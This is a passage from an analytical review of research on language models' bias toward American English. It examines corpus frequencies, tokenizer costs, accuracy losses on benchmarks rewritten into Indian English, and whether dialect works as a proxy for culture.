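American forms lead in every cell. Wikipedia is the least American of the six and BookCorpus the most.

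The word counts ignore context, so they overcount both British and American words. An American who writes "lift the box" adds to the count for British *lift*, and a British or Indian programmer who writes about a computer program adds to the count for American *program*. Nayeem and Rafiei removed one such pair, *mail* and *post*, from a dataset of Reddit summaries, where "post" usually meant an online post. The vocabulary column is less reliable than the spelling column because few spellings have a second meaning.

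The broad measure, called DiAlign, avoids part of this problem by looking at phrases of two to five words. For each phrase *g*, it compares the frequency in American books with the frequency in British books, using Google's scans:

LR(g) = log₂( frequency in American books / frequency in British books )

A positive log-ratio counts toward American English and a negative one toward British. To use invented frequencies, suppose "the color of" appears 32 times per million phrases in American books and 8 times in British ones. Its log-ratio is log₂(32/8) = 2. If "the colour of" appears 2 times per million in American books and 32 times in British ones, its log-ratio is log₂(2/32) = −4.

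DiAlign then weights each value by the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. It multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs. "The color of" gets a weight of 1.5 × 24/40 = 0.9 and adds 1.8 to the American total. "The colour of" gets 1.5 × 30/34 = 1.32 and adds 5.3 to the British total. A text that contains each phrase once would score 1.8/(1.8 + 5.3), or 25 percent American. The British spelling counts for more here because American books rarely use it, while British books sometimes use the American one.

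Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC, and it identified the right variety of English 93 percent of the time. The two outlets also differ in topic and house style, so the task may be easier than sorting ordinary web pages.

Post-training data also leans American. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public datasets for the 1,813 pairs and found 28.9 million occurrences, 76 percent of them American. The American share ranged from 65 percent in Databricks Dolly to 90 percent in WizardLM's instructions. The overall figure depends heavily on OpenOrca, which was 72 percent American and supplied more than a third of the occurrences. The American share was 81 percent in the datasets that teach a model which replies people prefer or consider safe.

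Databricks employees wrote Dolly, the least American set, while an OpenAI model generated most of WizardLM's data. This is only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that training on model output could increase the skew. If one model writes mostly American English and its output is used to train the next, the next model's training data contains a larger share of American English than web text would.

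These collections are publicly available. OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-4, which had the largest gap in the word-guessing test, so outsiders cannot tell whether that data had a similar mix.

### From frequency to tokens and prediction cost

Gaps in a tokenizer's sample text affect how it splits words. For example, Dodge and colleagues point out that C4's banned-word list removed every page containing the word "sex", so the tokenizer for Google's T5 model, whose English vocabulary came from C4, splits the word into "s" and "ex".

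British forms show a milder version of this. Nayeem and Rafiei ran their pairs through nine tokenizers and found that British vocabulary took 13 to 19 percent more tokens per word than American. GPT-4's tokenizer averaged 2.27 tokens for the American word and 2.64 for the British one. The gap for spelling was much smaller, at most 5.4 percent, and one Italian tokenizer used slightly fewer tokens for British spellings. Some of the difference may come from length instead of rarity, because *colour* has one more letter than *color*.

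These patterns can spread between countries through a shared tokenizer. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer split all 1,813 American and all 1,813 British forms exactly as GPT-4's did. Both tokenizers have the same 100,256 base tokens in the same order.

The practical effect of the extra tokens is tiny. At GPT-4's rates, ten British vocabulary words in a long message would add about four tokens. The probabilities that models assign are more important, and Nayeem and Rafiei measured these with pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The word is color." and "The word is colour." For each pair they calculated

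gap = prediction cost of the British sentence − prediction cost of the American sentence

They kept only spelling pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, so that the difference could not come from the tokenizer splitting one sentence into more pieces.

The tests covered five small open models from the Llama, StableLM, Ministral, Gemma and Falcon families, each before and after post-training. All ten versions gave the British sentences a higher loss, meaning a lower probability per token. The average gap ranged from 0.19 nats per token for Llama 3.1 8B before post-training to 0.42 for Falcon3 7B after it. Over a seven-token sentence, a gap of 0.19 adds up to 1.3, so the model assigns the American sentence about 3.8 times the probability of the British one. The web collections contain roughly three American spellings for each British one, so a ratio of about that size would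 be expected.

The gap was larger after post-training in all five model families, which is consistent with the higher share of American English in preference data. But developers change many things during post-training, and Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that the word mix caused the increase.

Surprisingly, every British sentence scored worse than its American counterpart in all ten models, even though the training text is not so uniform. Nayeem and Rafiei found that pairs with endings like *dialog* and *dialogue* are fairly balanced in the collections. Perhaps the strict subset left out the balanced pairs, in which case the average gap would be somewhat too large for British spelling as a whole.

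The sentences also mention a word without using it, and they give no hint of where the writer is from. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (Nielsen, Kirov and Roark, 2023) showed with T5 that context can shift a model's expectations. T5 is old but informative because its English training data is known to be C4. Among pairs of listed words that occur in the same C4 text, 74.6 percent are both American, 14.7 percent are both British and the rest are mixed.

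Nielsen and colleagues gave T5 one word with a distinctive spelling and measured which version of a second word it predicted. The table compares T5's predictions with the frequencies in C4.

| First word | Distance | Second word British, T5 (%) | Second word British, C4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Adjacent | 14 | 9 |
| American | Ten words apart | 17 | 7 |
| British | Adjacent | 61 | 62 |
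| British | Ten words apart | 52 | 73 |

Right after a British spelling, the probability T5 gave to another one almost exactly matched how often one followed in C4, its training data. This is the clearest evidence that a model's predictions follow the counts in its corpus. But after ten neutral words, the effect was much weaker. Writers in C4 who began with British spelling mostly continued with it, while T5 gave British and American spellings nearly equal probability. A user who writes *colour* in the first line could see such a model switch to American spelling a sentence or two later.

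Newer models also lean toward American English when they write. Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 300 search questions and 300 questions from a Reddit forum, and asked for 50-word answers in English. DiAlign classified 69 to 79 percent of the answers to the search questions and 66 to 77 percent of those to the Reddit questions as American.

Asking for British English lowered the share of answers classified as American. On the search questions, GPT-4o's share fell from 79 to 45 percent, while StableLM's fell only from 74 to 70. Many of the 50-word answers probably contain no word that the two varieties spell differently, so DiAlign has to classify them from ordinary phrases, which may reflect the American subjects of many of the questions. This seems more likely than GPT-4o ignoring a plain instruction about spelling nearly half the time.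 Similar misclassification probably affects the default figures too.

### How much of this applies to India

Nayeem and Rafiei chose British English as a reference because its differences from American English are well documented, and because British rule left British conventions in the schools, courts and newspapers of countries such as India. They did not test any Indian English forms.

The results apply fairly directly to edited Indian English. An Indian newspaper that prints *colour*, *centre* and *lift* uses the forms that the audit found to be rarer, longer in tokens and less expected. A model's prediction score depends on the text, so the same sentence gets the same score whether a British or an Indian journalist wrote it.

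The 1,813 pairs leave out the Indian expressions *prepone*, *do the needful* and *lakh*, as well as missing articles and fixed question tags. These forms are probably rarer in web text than British ones, since Lucy and colleagues counted more than twice as many sites from Britain as from India, and British spelling is also common in Australia, Ireland and elsewhere. If models handle rarer forms less well, the gap should be larger for Indian forms than for British ones. Writing sentence pairs for the Indian forms would be a straightforward way to test this prediction.

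Measuring how common Indian forms are in a whole corpus would be harder. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest building an Indian reference collection from news and institutional sites, using the .in domain and publisher information. But three quarters of web documents have no regional clue in their address, and a sample of .in sites would consist largely of edited prose, with little of the conversation where Indian grammar is most distinctive.

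This mismatch also limits what the audit can explain about the word-guessing test, which used transcripts of speech. British spelling and the choice between *lift* and *elevator* had almost no role in the game, so even a strong preference for *color* over *colour* would not have lowered a model's score on those dialogues.

### Does rarity make a model misunderstand?

A model can find a question's wording improbable and still answer correctly, because accuracy depends on which answer it finds most probable after reading the question. For example, *preponed* is rare, so almost any model will give it a low probability in "The manager preponed Friday's meeting to". Two models could give it the same probability, but one that understands the word will expect "Thursday" or "Wednesday" next, while one that confuses it with *postponed* will expect "Monday".

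Nayeem and Rafiei compared their models' internal representations of matched sentences but did not measure accuracy on any task. They used the same kind of similarity score as Srirag and colleagues, here with a maximum of 1. In the final layer, American and British versions of a sentence scored 0.989, sentences with altered letters 0.928, and unrelated sentences 0.814. The comparison with altered letters is the useful one, because any two sentences that share all but one word will have similar representations. By this measure, the models process *colour* as a variant of *color* and not as a typing error.

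In the middle layers, the check barely distinguishes matched sentences, which scored 1.000, from unrelated ones, which scored 0.997. The test also covered only spelling, the easiest kind of difference to overcome, so it doesn't measure how models handle *do the needful*, whose meaning a reader can't work out from its letters.

Another reason to doubt that a small share of the data must mean poor understanding is that understanding may depend more on the absolute amount of text. A model's default, by contrast, follows relative frequency, so it will predict *color* over *colour* however large the corpus grows. If Indian pages in C4 are of average length, their 1.7 percent comes to about 2.7 billion tokens, which would take someone reading two hours a day well over a century to read. PARAM-1's English text is more than twenty times as large as C4. A model could therefore write American English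 by default and still have been trained on enough Indian English to understand it well.

This argument is weaker for particular words and constructions. An expression that appears on one in 100,000 Indian pages is rare, and the pages that contain it may not make its meaning clear.

Some evidence does link unfamiliar forms to worse performance. Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis, in a 2023 study cited by Nayeem and Rafiei, found that search models did worse when a query and a document followed different spelling conventions. An Indian user searching American documents for *colour* would face this mismatch. But the task is matching text, and a spelling difference can hurt a search model that could easily explain the word.

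Dodge and colleagues also make this claim, writing that removing text by minority groups directly causes models to perform poorly for those groups. They did not test it by training a model with and without the removed text.

If rarity in the training data lowers accuracy, models should do even worse with speakers from countries that have less web text than India. By Dodge and colleagues' count, India has more than a hundred times as many pages as Nigeria. The recordings behind the word-guessing test include Nigerian players, but Srirag and colleagues compared only the Indian and American games. British speakers would be an equally useful group, because their forms are rare enough to be harder to predict but their cultural references are familiar to models. If models did as well on British games as on American ones, the difficulty of predicting rarer forms would seem a poor explanation for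 the Indian gap on its own.

The decisive experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same amount of text, with different shares of Indian English, and compare the two versions on the same Indian dialogues. Nayeem and Rafiei identify retraining on rebalanced data as the way to establish cause, but have not done it. Training a finished model further on Indian English is much cheaper, but an improvement would show only that more data helps, because extra training can improve a model whatever caused its original weakness.

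## The wording explanation: models misread Indian English grammar and vocabulary

A model can assign a sentence a low probability and still interpret it correctly, so testing whether Indian English wording causes errors requires changing only the wording. Researchers do this by rewriting Standard American English benchmark questions with Indian English features and keeping the correct answers the same. Models usually do slightly worse on the rewritten questions, typically by one to four percentage points. This loss is far smaller than the 22-point gap GPT-4 showed in the word-guessing game, and any rewording would probably cause some of it.

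One would expect some loss. In Indian English, the *dickey* is the trunk of a car, and a model that hasn't learned the word has to infer its meaning from context. Unfamiliar grammar can also mislead a model, because word order shows which parts of a sentence belong together. Most of the tests concern grammar because their rewriting rules come from eWAVE, an atlas that omits vocabulary and spelling.

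### How Multi-VALUE rewrites a question

Multi-VALUE, the program that Srirag and colleagues ran on the American game transcripts, rewrites text by applying rules. An example input is this question from SciQ, a set of science exam questions: "Which disease occurs when there is not enough hemoglobin in the blood?"

The program first parses the sentence, labeling each word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. It identifies "disease" as the subject of "occurs" and "blood" as the noun that goes with "in".

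It then checks which of the features that eWAVE lists for Indian English fit the question. Putting "the" where American English has "a" does not fit, because the question contains no "a". Moving a prepositional phrase to the front fits, because the question contains "in the blood". Dropping "the" and putting "occurs" in the progressive also fit.

When a rule fits, the program applies it with a probability based on the atlas's rating of how common the feature is. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of scale: 100 percent for a pervasive feature, 60 percent for a moderately common one, 30 percent for an extremely rare one and zero for an absent one. Thirty percent is high for an extremely rare feature. Multi-VALUE's designers raised the odds of uncommon features to put models under stress.

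If all three rules apply, the question becomes roughly "In blood which disease is occurring when there is not enough hemoglobin?" The answer choices and any accompanying passage stay in American English. "Anemia" is still correct, so a model that picks it for the original but not for the rewrite may have failed because of the wording.

### Small losses on three benchmarks

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert three benchmarks into six dialects, including Indian English. The benchmarks were SciQ, the school and professional exam MMLU, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers tested three models that are small by today's standards: Google's Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

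The program could not process about 17 percent of the MMLU questions. In each benchmark, it changed at least about 99 percent of the questions it could process. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | American English | Indian English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Gemma 2B | 71.3 | 68.1 | −3.2 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 81.2 | −4.2 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | 87.7 | 85.4 | −2.3 |
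| SciQ | Gemma 2B | 94.3 | 92.7 | −1.6 |
| SciQ | Mistral 7B | 96.6 | 95.8 | −0.8 |
| SciQ | GPT-4o-mini | 97.7 | 96.5 | −1.2 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.7 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 68.8 | −2.7 |

Each benchmark has more than 9,000 usable questions, so the margins of error are narrow, about 0.4 to 1.3 points by the formula for the gap between two percentages. All eight losses are larger than their margins, but Gemma's gain on MMLU is not. Gemma scores 34 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so its score had little room to fall.

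Pan and colleagues also measured how improbable each version of the questions was to a model trained on FineWeb, a large public web collection. Every dialect made the questions substantially less probable. Singaporean English did so the most and also had the largest overall drop in accuracy. This is some support for a link between low probability and wrong answers, but it rests on six dialects, and dropping "the" is a counterexample because it makes a sentence less expected yet rarely lowered accuracy.

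### The rules that did the most harm

To find out which features matter, Pan and colleagues applied each rule separately to every question where it could be used. The table lists the Indian English rules that had a statistically significant effect. Multi-VALUE treats all of these rules as obligatory, so it applies them whenever it can.

| Rule | Questions changed | Change in accuracy on those questions |
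|---|---|---|
| Fixed question tag | 3,759 | −2.25 |
| Prepositional phrase moved to the front | 14,760 | −1.77 |
| "The" in place of "a" | 11,881 | −0.61 |
| Yes-or-no question in statement order, or without its auxiliary verb | 12,960 | −0.48 |
| "A" dropped | 9,671 | −0.33 |
| Progressive used more widely | 12,400 | −0.33 |
| Plural where American English has a singular, as in *musics* | 15,760 | −0.29 |
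| *Wh*-question in statement order, or without its auxiliary verb | 10,926 | −0.27 |

Fixed tags lowered accuracy the most per question, but fronting caused more wrong answers in total because it changed about four times as many questions. Multiplying each loss by the number of questions gives about 260 additional wrong answers for fronting and 85 for tags. The eight rules together account for about 630 out of roughly 32,700 questions, or 1.9 points. The complete Indian English rewrite lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on the same questions, so these rules seem to account for nearly all of the loss, and fronting for about two fifths of it.

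This sum is valid only if rules do not interact. Pan and colleagues found that they do in Singaporean English, where dropping both prepositions and "be" lowered scores by 1.44 points, while the losses from dropping each separately add up to 0.83.

Fronting could plausibly cause misreadings. In the hemoglobin question, "in the blood" is originally next to the word it describes, and fronting moves it to the other end of the sentence. The reader then has to work out whether the disease or the shortage is in the blood. Changing "a" to "the" doesn't create this ambiguity.

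Pan and colleagues find that a few rules explain most of the damage. The three they highlight in their abstract are *it* for *there*, a missing "be" before a noun, and *y'all*. Their list assigns none of these to Indian English, so the finding has to be checked separately for that dialect. The table suggests that it holds, with a different set of rules.

### Lost answers and gained answers

Pan and colleagues mostly discuss another measure, which gives much larger figures. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in American English and calculated how many it missed after the rewrite. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini loses 9.2 points on MMLU instead of 2.7, and Gemma loses 18.7 points instead of gaining 0.6.

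The two measures use the same answers. Let A be the number of questions that a model gets right in American English, L the number it gets right in American English and wrong in Indian English, and G the number it gets wrong in American English and right in Indian English. With N questions in all,

net change = (G − L) / N

conditional loss = L / A

The conditional loss leaves out gains, so rewording can lower the score but never raise it. This omission matters because gains are not rare. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and rounded to the nearest ten.

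| Benchmark | Model | Right in American, wrong in Indian | Wrong in American, right in Indian | Conditional loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Gemma 2B | 870 | 570 | 13.1 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 780 | 390 | 9.8 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | 520 | 310 | 6.4 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 740 | 810 | 18.7 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 620 | 410 | 8.8 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 760 | 450 | 9.2 |

Worse wording is unlikely to help a model with 450 exam questions. More likely, the model was unsure about many questions, and any edit to the text could change its answer for better or worse. One of the errors that Pan and colleagues print seems to fit this explanation. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" when asked whether you can drive with a beer in Texas, but it answered "yes" when the question said "y'all" instead of "you", even though it surely knows what "y'all" means.

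The conditional measure can count a lucky guess as a dialect gap. If a model guesses correctly in American English and incorrectly in Indian English, its conditional loss rises even though it understood both versions equally well. Pan and colleagues defend the measure because it isolates questions a model can demonstrably answer in one dialect and not in another, but one correct answer does not demonstrate this. The abstract's "up to a 20% reduction" comes from this measure. On the net measure, no model lost more than 6.1 points on any benchmark in any of the six dialects.

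A neutral paraphrase would show how much of the loss is due to dialect. Researchers could reword each question in American English, changing about as many words as Multi-VALUE does, and test the models on the original, the paraphrase and the Indian English version. If the paraphrase is as easy as the original, gains and losses should balance on average. So if GPT-4o-mini's 450 gains on MMLU came from rewording alone, the model would also lose about 450 correct answers on the paraphrase, a conditional loss of 5.5 points with no dialect involved. Indian English would account for the remaining 3.7 points.

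Pan and colleagues compare the dialect versions only with the originals, which also leaves some doubt about whether dialect caused the net losses. BoolQ dates from 2019 and MMLU from 2020, so the models may have seen the exact wording of many questions during pretraining. Paraphrasing the questions in perfect American English would remove that advantage too, and might lower the models' scores by a point or two.

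### Letting a language model do the rewriting

A program that rewrites text by grammar rules can't check whether the result sounds natural, so other teams have used language models instead. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each of five dialects and asked it to rewrite questions from 12 benchmarks in those dialects. One of the Indian English examples is "Getting the accommodation has become very much difficult." Native speakers rated a sample of the rewrites on a seven-point scale, and the Indian English ones scored highest of the five dialects, with 6.45 for faithfulness to the original and 6.62 for fluency.

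A school arithmetic problem shows how GPT-4o's rewriting differs from Multi-VALUE's. Peter has two dollars, buys soda at 25 cents an ounce and leaves the store with 50 cents. Multi-VALUE's Indian English version ends with "How many ounce sodas buy?" GPT-4o wrote "How many ounces of cold drink did he buy?", which could appear in an Indian schoolbook. But it also changed the dollars to rupees and the cents to paise. The answer is still six ounces, but because the setting changed along with the wording, a difference in score could not be attributed to wording alone.

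Gupta and colleagues then discarded rewrites that were too close to the original, which they defined as a BLEU score of 0.7 or above. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short runs of words two texts share. For Indian English, the filter removed more than half of the rewrites on eight of the 12 benchmarks, including 60 percent on BoolQ. For Jamaican English, it removed almost none on most benchmarks.

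The filter removes questions whose Indian and American English versions are nearly identical, which makes the benchmark harder and less typical of Indian English. When GPT-4o wrote Indian English that native speakers found fluent, much of it was nearly identical to the American text. On the BoolQ questions that remained, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.6 points lower in Indian English than in American English. If it did equally well on both versions of the removed questions, its gap over the whole set would be about one point.

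The American scores in *EnDive* are also a poor baseline, because Gupta and colleagues seem to have compared the filtered Indian English questions with a different set of American ones. The filter left different questions for each dialect, but the American score for Meta's Llama 3 8B is the same in every comparison. Only 25 questions from the HumanEval coding benchmark remain for Indian English, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 4 percent. In that comparison, the American scores for four other models are all about 94 percent, which falls between the possible scores of 92 and 96.

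A low score in Indian English does not necessarily mean that a model misread the wording. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 33 percent in Indian English and 89 percent in American English when it was not told to reason. When told to think step by step, it scored 92 percent in Indian English and 90 percent in American English. Without that instruction, it scored between 33 and 36 percent in the other four dialects too. Misreading the dialect would be unlikely to lower the score by 56 points without the instruction and not at all with it. More likely, the model skipped the working on the dialect problems and wrote it out on the American ones.

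*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. One language model applied eWAVE features one at a time, following written instructions, and a second rejected any change that altered the meaning. The team rewrote six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English and tested seven models. The June 2025 version does not include Indian English. The team grouped eWAVE's varieties by similarity and kept the groups containing well-known dialects, which left 18, from Australian to Welsh English. The other 20 varieties imitate learners with ten different first languages, none of them Indian.

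All three teams tested GPT-4o-mini, so their results can be compared. The Multi-VALUE rows below come from Pan and colleagues. The GPT-4o rows, which used step-by-step reasoning, come from Gupta and colleagues. The Gemma rows come from Lee and colleagues and are averaged over their 18 dialects. WSC and WinoGrande test whether a model can tell which of two people or things a pronoun or a blank refers to.

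| Rewritten by | Dialect | Benchmark | American (%) | Rewritten (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-VALUE | Indian | BoolQ | 87.7 | 85.4 | −2.3 |
| Multi-VALUE | Indian | SciQ | 97.7 | 96.5 | −1.2 |
| Multi-VALUE | Indian | MMLU | 71.5 | 68.8 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | Indian | BoolQ | 89.1 | 86.5 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | Indian | GSM8K | 89.6 | 92.1 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o | Indian | WSC | 85.4 | 55.6 | −29.8 |
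| Gemma 2 27B | 18 others | MMLU | 76.3 | 74.6 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 others | GSM8K | 93.0 | 90.5 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 others | WinoGrande | 70.5 | 60.6 | −9.9 |

BoolQ is the only benchmark that two teams tested in Indian English, and they found similar gaps of 2.3 and 2.6 points. The *EnDive* figure comes from about 400 questions and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the agreement is partly luck. No method produced a loss of more than 3 points for this model on factual questions and arithmetic. GPT-4 lost more than that when Srirag and colleagues added Indian grammar to the word-guessing dialogues, perhaps because a short clue gives a model less information to work with than an exam question does.

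Unlike the other tests, the pronoun tests need a different explanation. GPT-4o-mini's score of 55.6 percent on WSC is close to guessing, and its scores in the other four dialects were also between 50 and 54 percent. Jamaican and Indian English have little grammar in common, so it would be strange for both to confuse the model equally. The rewriting probably damaged the questions. A WSC question asks what a particular pronoun refers to, so it can't be answered if the rewrite drops or replaces that pronoun.

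WinoGrande shows signs of the same fault. On the versions that imitate learners, each of the seven models Lee and colleagues tested averaged below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They report that dialect lowers models' scores by 1.3 points on knowledge tests and 4.7 on reasoning tests. WinoGrande accounts for most of the drop on reasoning tests, so the fault affects their overall result.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that models trained to reason are more robust to dialect, naming OpenAI's o4-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Across the six benchmarks, o4-mini lost an average of 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini scored 6.6 points higher in dialect than in American English on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. This is more likely to reflect a problem with its American English score than better handling of dialect. Without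 HellaSwag, o4-mini lost 3.7 points and GPT-4o-mini 3.1. The evidence that reasoning helps a model handle unfamiliar grammar is therefore weak.

### Is machine-made dialect a caricature?

A critic can accept all these measurements and still object that they have little to do with how Indians speak. A model that fails on "How many ounce sodas buy?" has failed on a question that Multi-VALUE generated and that Indians would not ask.

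Counts of real speech support the objection. Multi-VALUE treats the wider use of the progressive as obligatory in Indian English, and this rule altered 12,400 questions, more than a third of them. In the transcripts that Demszky and colleagues studied, progressives with stative verbs were among the rarest features. The program also adds a fixed question tag wherever it can, far more often than those speakers did. In addition, eWAVE describes spontaneous speech, while benchmark questions are written.

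Speakers of several dialects, including Indian English, checked Multi-VALUE's output during its development. The check does not fully answer the objection, because a rule can be correct on its own and still produce nonsense when combined with six others. Oh and colleagues found this when they asked native speakers to review dialogues written with eWAVE features. The reviewers called many of the changes exaggerated, outdated or wrongly applied. This is partly because eWAVE entries can be too broad. "A second person plural other than *you*" covers both *y'all* and *youse*, and a program may pick the one that nobody in the country uses.

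The team then had people from each country rate the features in the eWAVE atlas again. For India, three native speakers or linguists rated how common each feature is, from 1 for never used to 4 for required, and the majority decided. They also marked whether an AI assistant should use the feature in its own replies. On average over six dialects, the new ratings agreed with eWAVE on 34 percent of features for users' speech and 16 percent for assistants' replies. Agreement was lower for Indian English, at 18 percent for users' speech and 2 percent for assistants' replies.

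Only the figure for users bears on whether the tests are fair, because Pan and colleagues rewrote questions that a person might ask. The 2 percent figure for assistants is no evidence that the atlas is wrong about India, because a feature can be typical of Indian English and still be out of place in an assistant's reply. For example, every rater in the project said that people often use *like* as a filler word but that an assistant should not.

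If the 18 percent agreement means identical ratings on the four-point scale, a feature that moved from "required" to "common" counts as a disagreement, though Indians do use it. But random ratings on such a scale would match about a quarter of the time, so the lower figure suggests that the raters shifted most features in the same direction, presumably toward less common. In the five dialects with three raters each, the raters were also fairly consistent, with all three agreeing on whether a feature exists in 82 percent of cases.

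Oh and colleagues used the new ratings to write their own dialogues, with Indian vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. They also ran the *Trans-EnV* method on Indian English, which its developers had not done. Indian readers preferred the new dialogues to the *Trans-EnV* versions in about 99 percent of comparisons. One reader called a *Trans-EnV* dialogue "grammatically broken and awkward".

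Readers compared pairs of assistant replies written in dialect. One reply in each pair contained every feature that raters considered normal for users, and the other contained only the features they had approved for assistants. Indian readers preferred the more restrained reply in 53 percent of pairs, had no preference in 41 percent and preferred the fuller dialect in 6 percent. Across all six dialects, the average preference for the restrained replies was 81 percent. Either Indian readers mind informal grammar less than Irish or Nigerian readers do, or the two sets of Indian replies were harder to tell apart.

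Oh and colleagues show that the dialect in earlier tests was unnatural, but not that the accuracy gap is an artifact of that dialect. Their dialogues test whether a model can name a user's dialect and choose a matching reply. The researchers did not measure how many exam questions a model answers correctly when the questions are written in their more natural Indian English.

The best reply to the charge that machine-made dialect is a caricature comes from research on African American English. In a 2025 study cited by Pan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues had people write the dialect versions and found that models lost more accuracy on these than on versions made by Multi-VALUE. If machine-made dialect were just a harder, garbled version of the real thing, models should have done better on the human text. People also change vocabulary, idiom and spelling when they rewrite a text, and Multi-VALUE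 does not. A model could handle the program's odd grammar and still fail on ordinary dialect words that it has rarely seen.

Indian English may not follow this pattern. An Indian writing a chemistry question would probably produce something close to the American text, as GPT-4o did in most of the rewrites that *EnDive* discarded. Indian vocabulary would matter more in a question about a flat that costs 90 lakh or a meeting that someone has preponed, but the standard benchmarks contain very few such questions.

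## The cultural explanation: dialect as a stand-in for culture

According to the cultural explanation, language models do worse with Indian speakers because they miss what the speakers refer to and take for granted, and dialect is a usable sign of such references. For example, a model can correctly define a lakh as 100,000 but fail to judge whether 90 lakh is a lot to pay for a flat in Pune. Models do fail on a good deal of Indian subject matter, but dialect is a poor measure of that failure. Using dialect this way confuses how people phrase things with what they talk about, and treats India's many cultures as one.

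### From dialect to culture

Srirag and colleagues state the connection in a few words. They call dialect "an artifact of one's culture" and say that they consider dialect differences "as a proxy to culture". They don't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. A community's dialect is a product of its culture.
2. People who speak Indian English therefore tend to refer to Indian things and rely on Indian assumptions.
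3. A model that knows little about these things will do worse on their conversations than on American ones.
4. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 did worse on the Indian conversations.
5. The gap therefore shows how badly the models serve Indian culture.

The first premise is true but weaker than it looks, because culture is not the only thing that shapes a dialect. When a Hindi speaker leaves out an article in English, for example, the omission reflects Hindi grammar rather than the speaker's customs.

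The conclusion also assumes that nothing else made the Indian conversations harder. That is doubtful, since the Indian dialogues were longer, the target words tended to be Western, and clues that relied on shared culture, such as using *idli* to lead to Adele, caused about as many errors in American games as in Indian ones.

The game used the same pool of words in every country, which kept the topics similar. This makes the recordings a better test of dialect but a worse test of what a model knows about India.

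### Dialect among other stand-ins

Researchers who test language models on culture almost always measure a simpler proxy. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that none explicitly defined culture. In practice, each team's choice of dataset determined what it measured. Of these papers, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both.

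A demographic proxy identifies a group of people by country, language, religion, age or class, while a semantic proxy identifies a part of life, such as food, kinship terms, manners or values. Every study needs both. For example, a study of Indian festivals uses India as its demographic proxy and festivals as its semantic proxy.

Dialect is a demographic proxy for culture, and a finer one than language, since "English" puts Mumbai and Chicago in the same group. It is also more practical than country, because a developer with anonymous messages can look for dialect features in the text but usually can't see where the writers grew up. The word game, however, had no particular semantic proxy. Its words ranged over singers, jobs and oceans, so we can't tell from a low score which part of Indian life, if any, the models misunderstood.

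### Three requirements for a proxy

A good proxy for culture has to track culture, add no large confound, and not hide differences within the group, but dialect has trouble with all three.

Dialect tracks Indian culture loosely because many Indians write English close to the American standard, as suggested by the near-identical rewrites that Gupta and colleagues discarded. A Chennai lawyer's letter about a family property dispute could be full of Indian law and custom but contain no dialect features, so a test that uses dialect to detect Indian culture would miss it. The same test would count a Hyderabad player's description of Adele as Indian culture because of its grammar.

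Indians also express much of their culture in Hindi, Tamil and other languages, and a test in English can misrepresent how models behave in those languages. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapted an American test of social stereotypes to India and translated it into seven Indian languages. A typical item describes two people, names their groups, and asks which one did something bad. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". Five families of open models gave more biased answers in the Indian languages than in English, often by a wide margin. The content was the same in every language, so testing only in English would have understated the bias.

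The main confound is wording. Models lose one to four points on benchmark questions when only the grammar changes, so part of any dialect gap is unrelated to culture.

The clearest evidence of flattening is in *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Indians in different regions share the same everyday knowledge. Five people from each of five regions answered the same 611 questions, such as what gift people usually give to new parents. A region counted as having an answer if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and the answer was the same everywhere for only 52 of those (39.4 percent). For example, when asked which times of year bring the most discounts, participants in the north, west and center named the festival of Diwali, those in the south named Diwali and Pongal, and those in the east named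 Durga Puja.

That percentage is rough. The researchers counted "Diwali" and "Diwali and Pongal" as different answers, which lowers agreement, and even two groups of five people from the same region would sometimes disagree. But the calculation also leaves out every question on which some region had no agreed answer, which hides disagreement within regions.

Even after a generous allowance for these problems, a lot of variation remains. This matters for the word game because all the Indian players were Telugu speakers recruited in Hyderabad. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight models to choose among regional answers without naming a region, the models picked central and northern answers 30 to 40 percent more often than expected. If models lean toward northern customs, the gap might have been smaller with players in Delhi.

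A national label hides other divisions besides region. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that researchers tend to overlook caste because they take their demographic categories mostly from Western discussions of diversity.

### What models know about India

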